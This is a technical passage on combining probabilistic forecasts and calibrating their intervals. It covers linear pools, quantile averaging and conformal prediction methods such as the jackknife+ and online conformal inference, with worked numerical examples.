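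Knüppel and Krüger (2019), in *Forecast uncertainty, disagreement, and the linear pool*, argue for leaving disagreement out of the combined variance. Disagreement inflates the variance and may carry no information about the size of the error. In the five-forecast example with normal errors, the gaps between forecasts are statistically independent of the average's error, so the pool's widening when forecasters disagree is unrelated to the size of that error. Knüppel and Krüger prove a similar result for normally distributed forecasts with equal biases, constant stated variances and the weights that minimise the combined error variance. They also show that for equally accurate forecasts, the weights that give the best central forecast make the pool's excess width as large as possible.

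Their alternative, the centred linear pool, shifts every distribution so that it is centred on the combined forecast, then averages them. In the example its variance is 2, which is still too large but closer to the correct value than the ordinary pool's. It outperformed the ordinary pool in their simulations and in forecasts of inflation and stock returns.

One could also subtract the disagreement from the average variance. This pool mostly did best in Knüppel and Krüger's simulations, but they consider it difficult to apply in practice. Subtracting the long-run average disagreement gives 1.2 in the example, but only because the inputs are honest. Subtracting each case's own disagreement would narrow the interval most when the forecasters differ most.

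Disagreement among forecasters can be informative when uncertainty changes over time, because turbulent periods may both increase errors and drive forecasts apart. Knüppel and Krüger find that disagreement then tracks the average stated variance more closely as the number of forecasters grows and as uncertainty varies more. Disagreement is therefore useful mainly to someone who has only point forecasts, because accurate variances that change with conditions already provide the same information.

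The disagreement part can also be small. Krüger (2026), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, pooled a survey-based forecast of US inflation with a statistical model's. On average, disagreement made up 7% of the pool's own estimate of its expected score for the current quarter and 3% for a year ahead. But it made up about half of the current-quarter figure in the last quarter of 2008 and the second quarter of 2020. The survey was closer to the truth in both quarters because its participants had more recent information than the model.

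### When the inputs are overconfident

The best argument for the linear pool is that its extra width offsets overconfidence in the forecasts it combines. Gneiting and Ranjan suggest that this helps explain the pool's success in practice, because real forecasts are often too narrow.

In the five-forecast example, the linear pool's variance would be right on average if each forecaster were overconfident enough to state a variance of 0.4 instead of 2, since 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2. The centred pool would be right if each stated 1.2. Of the 11 language models that Qin and Andriushchenko tested, the best would have needed intervals about a third wider, which corresponds to stating a variance of about 1.2 in the example. The centred pool is about right for such forecasters, and the linear pool is still too wide. The worst model's overconfidence corresponds to a stated variance of about 0.56, at which the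 centred pool's 95% intervals would cover about 82% of outcomes and the linear pool's about 94%.

So neither pool is better in general. Disagreement between the forecasts provides a correction of a fixed size, but the error it is meant to correct varies in size, and a forecaster can't tell from the forecasts alone whether the correction is too large or too small.

The interval score penalizes an interval less for being too wide than for being too narrow by the same factor. The table gives the long-run results for the five-forecast example with honest inputs and normal errors.

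| Rule | Variance (true value 1.2) | Coverage of 80% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals | Score of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-variance formula | 0.4 | 54% | 74% | 8.1 |
| Formula widened by the Birge ratio | usually 0.4 | 55% | 75% | 8.0 |
| Known covariance matrix | 1.2 | 80% | 95% | 5.1 |
| Precision weights summing to 1, or centred pool | 2 | 90% | 99% | 5.7 |
| Linear pool | 2.8 on average | about 95% | over 99% | about 6.6 |

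A single forecast with the correct width also scores 6.6. The linear pool is therefore no better at this level than picking one of the five forecasts at random, because its excess width cancels the gain from its more accurate centre. The linear pool still scores much better than the inverse-variance formula.

### Averaging quantiles and adjusting the pool

Quantile averaging combines forecasts by averaging their quantiles at each level. For example, the combination's 90% quantile is the mean of the five forecasts' 90% quantiles. Averaging the ends of the forecasts' intervals does this at two levels. If the forecasts are normal, the combination is also normal, and its standard deviation is the average of theirs. In the five-forecast example, its variance is therefore 2, the same as the centred pool's.

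Krüger proved that, under mild conditions, quantile averages of honest forecasts are also too wide, but no wider on average than the linear pool. He measured width by the expected CRPS when outcomes are drawn from the forecast itself. In one of his examples, three forecasters each see a different part of what determines the outcome. The average variance is 4.17 for the linear pool and 3.5 for the quantile average, while the true variance is 2.83. The CRPS is nearly the same, at 0.96 for the pool and 0.95 for the quantile average, which is consistent with the earlier finding that the CRPS is a weak test of an interval's width.

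Neither method is consistently better in tests on real forecasts. Yu, Taylor and Meng compared them in *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*, using forecasts of weekly COVID-19 deaths in the US made one to four weeks ahead. Their score averages the penalties at 23 quantile levels. For the national total, quantile averaging scored 12% better than the linear pool. Across all 52 locations (the 50 states, Washington, D.C., and the nation), it was 4.5% worse on average when every location counted equally, but 1% better when they averaged the raw scores, because the nation's large numbers dominate that average.

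The better method also varied within a single distribution. In some states the linear pool did better in the lower tail and quantile averaging in the upper tail, and in others it was the reverse. Yu and colleagues therefore proposed radial averaging, which moves gradually from one method to the other across the distribution. When fitted to past weeks, it beat the linear pool by 4% across all locations and by 11% for the nation.

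Schulz, Köhler and Lerch (2026), in *Aggregating Distribution Forecasts from Deep Ensembles*, compared the two methods on 12 data sets. A deep ensemble is a set of similar neural networks, for example one network trained several times from different random starting points. The linear pool's extra spread typically helps when the individual networks are overconfident and hurts when they are calibrated. Schulz and colleagues also added a constant to quantile averaging to correct bias, and a multiplier to change the width. They fitted both on data that the networks hadn't trained on, and this version often did better than the linear pool.

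A forecaster can adjust a linear pool in a similar way. Gneiting and Ranjan describe a spread-adjusted pool, which multiplies the width of each input distribution by a factor c before averaging. One study they cite found values of c from 0.65 to 1.03 in weather forecasting, where the inputs were roughly calibrated. In the five-forecast example, c would have to be 0.45, because disagreement supplies a variance of 0.8 and leaves only 0.4 for the inputs. Lowering c doesn't reduce the disagreement, so the pool can't be narrowed without limit.

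Their beta-transformed pool instead adjusts the pool's cumulative probabilities with a flexible curve, so it can correct a pool that is too wide or too narrow. Like the multiplier and the factor c, the curve has to be estimated from past outcomes.

### Simple rules for people's intervals

Forecasters who ask people for intervals often have no past outcomes to fit a combining rule to. *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration* (Park and Budescu, 2015) compares several rules that don't need past outcomes. These are the mean of the interval ends, their median, the envelope, and a linear pool of normal distributions fitted to each person's interval. The paper also proposes a quartile rule, which uses the lower quartile of the lower ends and the upper quartile of the upper ends. This rule resembles an envelope but leaves out the most extreme answers.

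Their first data set had 90% intervals from 33 traders at a German bank and 62 students, for questions such as the length of the Orinoco. The intervals contained the right answer only 33% of the time for general knowledge and 22% for economics and finance. Taking the mean or median of the endpoints helped little, whatever the group size. Envelopes contained the right answer nearly 100% of the time. Coverage under the quartile rule was in between and hardly improved with groups larger than four. The linear pool worked well for one type of question and overcorrected for the other.

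Park and Budescu also tried trimming, dropping the highest and lowest tenth, or quarter, of the answers for each end of the interval before averaging. Coverage was noticeably higher than with the plain mean but lower than with the quartile rule.

In the second data set, 25 students gave 80% intervals for 48 quantities such as car prices and film takings. The mean, the median and the linear pool covered at most 65% of the outcomes at every group size. With groups of eight, the quartile rule covered 81.5%.

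The third data set was much closer to forecasting. Graduate business students predicted the prices of 40 anonymised stocks, and their 90% intervals covered 82% of outcomes. The quartile rule and the linear pool both covered more than 90% once groups had four members, and envelopes of eight people's intervals covered 99.4%. The median was best. Park and Budescu concluded that the quartile rule suits highly overconfident judges and the median suits slightly overconfident ones.

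The first two data sets are a weak test of the inverse-variance problem, because the answers to general-knowledge questions are already fixed and contain no irreducible noise. Errors on such questions come from what people don't know, so disagreement indicates the size of the errors better than it does for next month's share price. In the five-forecast example, where the input intervals have the right width and half of each error variance is noise, the quartile rule would turn 80% intervals into ones that cover about 96% of outcomes.

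How well a combining rule works also depends on the inputs when the forecasters are professionals. Park and Budescu describe a study by Anil Gaba, Ilia Tsetlin and Robert Winkler, in which 59 analysts at an Asian brokerage gave 90% intervals for five quantities one, two and three months ahead. With groups of up to 20, intervals built from the mean or median of the ends stayed overconfident, envelopes approached 100% coverage, and the linear pool removed much of the overconfidence. The ranking of rules in *Combining Interval Forecasts* varied with overconfidence and with dependence among the forecasters, and a forecaster needs some past outcomes to measure either.

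## Can intervals be widened afterwards until they keep their promise?

A forecaster who has past outcomes can use the combined forecast's past errors to see how wide its intervals should have been. The forecaster can then widen future intervals to match, without having to work out the right width from the forecasts alone.

The simplest version needs only held-out errors of the combined forecast. For each past case, the forecaster divides the absolute error by the standard deviation that the inverse-variance formula gave for that case. The forecaster then sorts the ratios and picks one near the top as the widening factor, which replaces the normal multiple of 1.64 for 90% intervals or 1.96 for 95% intervals. With 19 past cases, the factor for 90% intervals is the 18th smallest ratio.

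The bakery's combined forecast was 21 trays, with a claimed standard deviation of 1.60. Suppose the three largest ratios from 19 past Saturdays are 1.9, 2.2 and 2.7. The 90% factor is then 2.2, and the interval is 21 ± 3.5, or 17.5 to 24.5 trays. The formula's own 90% interval would have been 18.4 to 23.6.

This method allows for shared errors without estimating any correlations, because the error of the combined forecast already includes whatever the forecasters got wrong together. In the five-forecast example, the claimed variance is 0.4 and the true variance is 1.2, so the ratios have a standard deviation of √3, or 1.73, instead of 1. With a long record, the 90% factor would settle at 1.64 × 1.73 = 2.85, which gives the same interval as a known covariance matrix. The method estimates only this factor, instead of the 15 numbers needed for the matrix.

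The factor also corrects for overconfident suppliers and for variances taken from residuals. It can narrow intervals too. Covariance intersection assigns the combined forecast a variance of 2 in the same example, so its 95% factor would settle at about 1.52, well below 1.96.

If the forecast is biased, a factor based on absolute errors widens both sides of the interval. A forecaster can instead rank the signed ratios and set each end separately, which shifts the interval towards the side where outcomes usually fall. A 95% interval then needs at least 39 cases instead of 19, because each end has its own 2.5% limit.

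### Why the 18th of 19?

If past and future Saturdays are exchangeable, and the forecaster calculates the new ratio in the same way as the old ones, then the new ratio is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 20 ratios. The outcome falls inside the interval exactly when the new ratio is no larger than the 18th smallest old one, that is, when it ranks among the lowest 18 of the 20. The probability of that is 18/20, or 90%. The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the error distribution, so it also holds for skewed or heavy-tailed errors.

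For n cases and a nominal level of 1 − α, the widening factor is the ratio with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest. A factor chosen to cover 90% of the past cases would cover too few new ones. With 20 cases, it is the 18th smallest ratio, but a new case's ratio can fall in any of 21 places among them, so coverage is only 18/21, or about 86%.

With 19 cases, the factor for a 95% interval is the largest ratio, because the new ratio has a 19 in 20 chance of being no larger. With 18 cases, that chance is only 18/19, or 94.7%, so the rule gives an infinitely wide interval. The rule needs at least 4 cases for 80% intervals, 9 for 90% and 99 for 99%. A forecaster with fewer cases has to assume something about the shape of the errors. If they are normal and unbiased, the forecaster can multiply the root mean square of the ratios by a multiple from the t distribution, which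 is 2.23 for a 95% interval from 10 cases.

Statisticians call this approach conformal prediction, and Vladimir Vovk and colleagues set out its theory in a 2005 book. In *pintervals*, Randahl, Hjort and Williams (2026) describe software that applies it to any model that produces point forecasts. The ratio is one example of what they call a non-conformity score, a measure of how unusual a case looks compared with the others.

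### How noisy is a factor from a short record?

The 90% guarantee is an average over all the records a forecaster might have had. The true coverage of the factor an owner gets from one set of 19 Saturdays may be higher or lower. If the cases are independent, that coverage follows a beta distribution with parameters k, the rank, and n + 1 − k. For the 18th of 19 ratios, the distribution has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points. The table shows the coverage level that one forecaster in twenty would fall below.

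| Past cases | 80% intervals | 90% intervals | 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 64% | 77% | 85% |
| 39 | 69% | 81% | 88% |
| 99 | 73% | 85% | 91% |

A short record therefore gives only a rough factor, but the alternatives are often worse. In the five-forecast example, the formula's 95% intervals cover 74% of outcomes, below even the unlucky result from 19 cases. The root-mean-square factor is slightly steadier if the errors are normal. With 19 cases, the coverage of its 90% intervals has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points instead of 6.5.

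### When the forecaster also fits the weights

The ranking argument works directly if the forecaster applies a fixed formula to forecasts and variances that suppliers published before the outcomes. If the forecaster fits weights or variances to past outcomes, the errors on those cases will be too small to compare with the error on a new case.

Split conformal prediction avoids this by dividing the record at random. The forecaster fits everything on one part, then ranks the errors on the other. If the cases are exchangeable, coverage is at least the nominal level. If ties are also impossible, coverage exceeds that level by at most 1/(m + 1), where m is the number of ranked cases. Fitting on fewer cases makes the forecast less accurate. With 40 cases, five forecasts and weights that sum to 1, fitting on 20 cases instead of 40 raises the error variance by about 14%, so the intervals are about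 7% wider. The factor is also noisier because it comes from only 20 errors.

The plain leave-one-out interval uses every case both to fit the combination and to measure its errors. The forecaster computes all the LOO errors, fits the combination again to the full record, and places the appropriate quantiles of the LOO errors around the new forecast. The ranking argument doesn't quite apply here, because the LOO errors come from fits to n − 1 cases and the new forecast comes from a fit to n.

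Most methods give nearly the same forecast when one case is left out, but some can give a very different one, so the plain interval has no guaranteed minimum coverage. For example, a contrived program could forecast the mean of the record when the number of cases is odd, and the mean plus 100 when it is even. With 20 cases, each LOO forecast uses 19, so the LOO errors look ordinary. The final forecast uses all 20, so it is wrong by about 100 and the interval misses almost every time.

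*Conditional predictive inference for high-dimensional stable algorithms* (Steinberger and Leeb, 2018) gives conditions that exclude such cases. The forecast must change little when one case is omitted, and the error in estimating the predictable part of the outcome must stay bounded as the record grows, though it need not shrink to zero. Coverage is then close to nominal for the forecaster's actual record, as well as on average over possible records.

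*Leave-one-out prediction intervals in linear regression models with many variables* (Steinberger and Leeb, 2016) states the conditions for regression. The order of the cases must not matter, the size of the estimation error must settle at a fixed value, and the influence of any one case must vanish. In addition, either the explanatory variables must be normally distributed or the estimation error must be spread over many coefficients. The regression errors can have almost any distribution.

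These results matter most when a model has many variables. With 100 cases and 50 normally distributed variables, the residuals of a least-squares fit have about half the variance of the noise, but errors on new cases have about twice its variance. A 95% interval based on the residuals would therefore cover only about 67% of outcomes. Dividing each residual by 1 minus its leverage, which is about 0.5 here, gives the LOO error, and these errors have about the right variance. But the theory applies to long records, so it gives little assurance when five weights are fitted to 20 cases.

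In 2021, Rina Foygel Barber, Emmanuel Candès, Aaditya Ramdas and Ryan Tibshirani proposed the jackknife+, which has a guarantee for records of any length. With 19 cases, the forecaster makes 19 fits, each without one case. Each fit forecasts the new case, and the forecaster subtracts and adds the size of that fit's error on its omitted case, which gives 19 lower values and 19 upper values. The 90% interval runs from the second smallest lower value to the second largest upper value. If all 19 fits give the same forecast, this interval matches the plain one with absolute errors. The contrived program causes no trouble, because every fit uses 18 cases.

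The guaranteed coverage is 1 − 2α, so a 90% interval covers at least 80% of outcomes when cases are exchangeable and the method ignores their order. The proof treats the 19 old cases and the new one as players in a tournament. For each pair, it fits the method to the other 18 cases, and the case with the larger error wins. If the new outcome lies above the interval, it lies above at least 18 of the 19 upper values, so the new case wins at least 18 of its 19 games. The new case also wins at least 18 games if its outcome lies below the interval.

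At most three of the 20 players can win 18 or more games. If four players had each lost at most one game, they would have at most four losses between them, but the six games they played against each other must have produced six. The new case is as likely as any other to be one of these top players, so the probability of a miss is at most 3/20. Coverage is therefore at least 85% for 19 cases, and the same argument gives a lower bound that approaches 80% as the number of cases grows. This is a worst case, and Barber and colleagues found coverage close to the nominal level in their experiments.

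### Intervals for an average of wrong models

Qu and colleagues use a fourth approach, full conformal prediction, to give intervals to averages of models that may all be wrong. Their method fits the models and the weights to the whole record plus the new case, whose outcome is still unknown. The forecaster tries many possible values for it:

1. Add the new case to the record with a trial outcome, such as 20 trays.
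2. Refit every model and the weights to this enlarged record.
3. Calculate the absolute residuals of all n + 1 cases, including the new one.
4. Count the cases, including the new one, whose residual is at least as large as the new one's, and divide by n + 1.
5. Keep the trial value if this share is greater than α.

The interval consists of the trial values that aren't rejected. Including the new case in the fit shrinks its residual, but the old cases' residuals shrink in the same way, so the ranking argument still holds. Coverage is at least 1 − α for exchangeable cases, and at most 1/(n + 1) higher if the residuals have a continuous distribution. The guarantee holds however the forecaster chooses the weights, as long as the order of the cases doesn't affect them. The method needs a complete refit for every trial value, but Qu and colleagues also offer a split version that needs only one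 fit.

Simulations of both versions used 150 cases, 16 regression models and six ways of choosing weights. The true relationship had infinitely many terms, so every model was wrong. Over 500 repetitions, the 90% intervals covered about 90% of outcomes or slightly more under every weighting method. The split version's intervals were only slightly longer.

Qu and colleagues tested the methods on real data from 414 house sales in Taipei and New Taipei. They used 63 regression models, one for each combination of six features, such as the age of the house and the distance to the nearest metro station. They held out each house in turn and built its interval from the other 413. Coverage was within one percentage point of the nominal level for every method.

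That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Whichever house is held out, the enlarged record is the same full set of 414 sales when the trial price equals the house's real price. The real price therefore falls inside the 90% interval exactly when the house's residual is not among the 41 largest in a single fit to all the sales. Apart from rounding in the trial prices, 373 of the 414 real prices, or 90.1%, must fall inside their intervals, however bad the models are. Results from the split version can vary more, but the test still picks the new house from the same set as the others, so it creates the exchangeability that the theorem requires.

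The Taipei results are more informative about width. Equal weights gave less accurate forecasts here than estimated weights, and their 90% intervals were about 9% wider. Splitting the record made the 95% intervals 4% to 8% wider. Qu and colleagues also adapted the intervals to each house by modelling how the size of the residuals depends on the house's features. At the 95% level, these intervals were 4% to 9% wider on average, but narrower for cheaper houses and wider for expensive ones.

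Their forecasts of the equity premium are a better test of coverage because they are made in time order. Each of the 100 monthly forecasts used the previous 212 months and averaged 20 models with one predictor each. The 95% intervals covered 94% to 96% of outcomes and the 90% intervals covered 90% to 91%, depending on how the models were weighted. For data in time order, the theory guarantees the right coverage only in long records from a process that doesn't change. With 100 forecasts, a coverage figure near 90% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the test would probably miss a small shortfall.

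### Tuning a model until its leave-one-out coverage is right

A single factor stretches all intervals in the same proportion. Acharki and colleagues instead change the settings of a Gaussian process, which control both its variance and how quickly its predictions can vary from one point to the next. For the upper end of a 90% interval, they look for settings at which 95% of the outcomes lie below the leave-one-out forecast plus 1.64 predicted standard deviations. For the lower end, they look for settings at which 5% lie below the forecast minus 1.64 standard deviations. Many settings meet each condition, so for each end they choose those that change the originally fitted distribution least.

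Tuning can correct intervals that are far too narrow or far too wide. In one test with an artificial function, a Gaussian process was fitted by minimising its squared leave-one-out errors, and its 90% intervals covered only 45% of new cases. Tuning tripled their width and raised coverage to 88%. When the same kind of fit allowed for measurement noise that wasn't there, the intervals covered every new case. Tuning made them about a fifth as wide and lowered coverage to 85%.

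Those figures also show why tuned intervals need testing on cases that weren't used for tuning. For the two functions that the original models fitted poorly, LOO coverage after tuning was 90.0% in all six tests because the method set it to that value. Coverage on new cases ranged from 85.3% to 92.6%. With 150 new cases in each test, the standard error is about 2.4 percentage points, so chance could explain most of that range.

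Acharki and colleagues also predicted the first-year output of about 1,850 gas wells in Ohio. The original 80% intervals covered 92.6% and 94.1% of wells in two held-out validation sets. After tuning, they covered 81.0% and 83.2% and were about 10% narrower.

### When the order of cases matters

Time series usually aren't exchangeable. If the bakery's errors have grown since a competitor opened, the newest ratio is more likely than the others to be among the largest, and a factor calculated from old Saturdays will be too small. Online conformal methods address this by adjusting the interval after every outcome.

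In the simplest version, the forecaster adjusts the half-width after each outcome. A miss increases it by η(1 − α) and a hit reduces it by ηα, where η is a step size the forecaster chooses. With 90% intervals (α = 0.1) and η = 0.5 trays, a miss adds 0.45 trays and a hit removes 0.05. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the half-width stays level only if one outcome in ten falls outside its interval.

If errors have some maximum size, the half-width stays bounded. It shrinks when it exceeds that maximum, because no outcome misses, and grows when it falls below zero, because every outcome misses. Since its total change is bounded, the share of misses must approach one in ten. This argument requires no other assumption about the data.

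Wang and Hyndman (2026), in *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting*, give a bound on the remaining discrepancy. For a forecast h steps ahead, the share of misses after N outcomes differs from α by at most

(b + |q₀| + ηh) / (ηN)

where b is the largest possible error and q₀ is the starting half-width. If the owner forecasts one day ahead, errors never exceed 10 trays and the half-width starts at 4, the bound is 29 percentage points after 100 forecasts and 2.9 after 1,000. Actual coverage is usually much closer, but a company with three years of monthly data gets no useful promise from the bound. A larger step size tightens it but makes the interval's width jump about more.

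This guarantee is weaker than the one for exchangeable cases because it concerns only the average over time. A forecaster could meet a 90% target by giving an infinitely wide interval on nine days out of ten and an empty one on the tenth.

Other online methods use the same feedback differently. Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, adjusts the nominal level that the forecaster uses to pick the factor. Conformal PID control, which is modelled on and named after engineering controllers, combines the running half-width with a correction for accumulated misses and a forecast of the next error.

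The forecaster learns the error of a seven-day forecast only after seven days, so corrections to forecasts several steps ahead are delayed. Wang and Hyndman extended PID control to handle this delay. They also proposed a method that predicts the next error from past errors at the same horizon and from errors at shorter horizons. The long-run guarantee holds even if those predictions are poor, because the correction for accumulated misses doesn't depend on them.

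They tested the methods on daily electricity demand in the Australian state of Victoria from 2012 to 2014, forecasting one to seven days ahead. The intervals from methods that rank past errors in a moving window of 100 cases covered too few outcomes in many periods after September 2014. Both their own methods gave wider intervals and largely avoided this. The one that uses errors across horizons gave intervals 19% narrower than extended PID control at three days and 22% narrower at seven. In a simulation, though, both methods gave intervals that were wider and varied more in width than those of their rivals.

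These tests used a single forecasting model, but the methods need only the errors of a point forecast, so they apply to combined forecasts in the same way.

### Right on average, wrong for some cases

Widening every interval by the same factor corrects average coverage, but it leaves some intervals too narrow and others too wide, because the inverse-variance formula doesn't understate every variance equally. Suppose that in the five-forecast example the forecasters' own error variance is 0.25 in half the cases and 4 in the other half, and the noise variance is always 1. The formula gives combined variances of 0.25 and 1, but the true ones are 1.05 and 1.8. The formula's variance is too small by a factor of 4.2 when the forecasters are precise and 1.8 when they aren't. A widening factor that gives 95% coverage overall would cover about 91% of outcomes in the first group and 99% in the second.

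Ranking the plain errors instead of the ratios would reverse the problem, covering about 98% of outcomes in the first group and 92% in the second. Neither method comes close to equal coverage, because the right width depends on the noise, which the formula leaves out.

The forecaster can divide each error by a better measure of how hard the case is. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) predicts the missing benchmark scores of AI models. It estimates how reliable each prediction is from the disagreement among several predictors and other signals, such as how many scores a model already has, and uses this estimate to produce conformally calibrated 90% intervals. Disagreement is a poor guide when most of the predictors' error comes from noise they share.

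Forecasters can also rank errors separately within groups, which Randahl and colleagues call Mondrian conformal prediction. This guarantees average coverage in each group, but each group then needs its own 19 cases for a 95% interval. If some groups are too small, the forecaster can pool groups with similar error distributions. Wang and Hyndman cite proofs that guaranteeing coverage for every individual case, without assumptions about the distribution, would require intervals of infinite average length whenever the cases differ along a continuous scale.

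### Testing a widened interval

The cases used to set the factor can't also test it, so a forecaster may try an outer loop, which removes each case in turn and works out the factor from the rest. This is a weak test when the factor is set by rank and the combination formula is fixed. With 20 cases, each held-out case is a hit exactly when its ratio is among the 18 smallest of all 20, so the count is always 18, just as coverage for the Taipei houses had to reach 90%. An outer loop is informative when removing a case changes something else, such as fitted weights or the settings of a Gaussian process, or when the factor relies on normal errors. It also gives fair interval scores for comparing the widened intervals with those from another method.

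To check whether future cases resemble past ones, the forecaster needs outcomes that came later than those used to set the factor. Koyun's trial simulator had lower coverage in later trials than in held-out trials from the same period. An owner with 40 Saturdays on record could set the factor on the first 19 and count hits on the other 21, updating the factor each week. That would catch a severe failure, but not a shortfall of a few percentage points.
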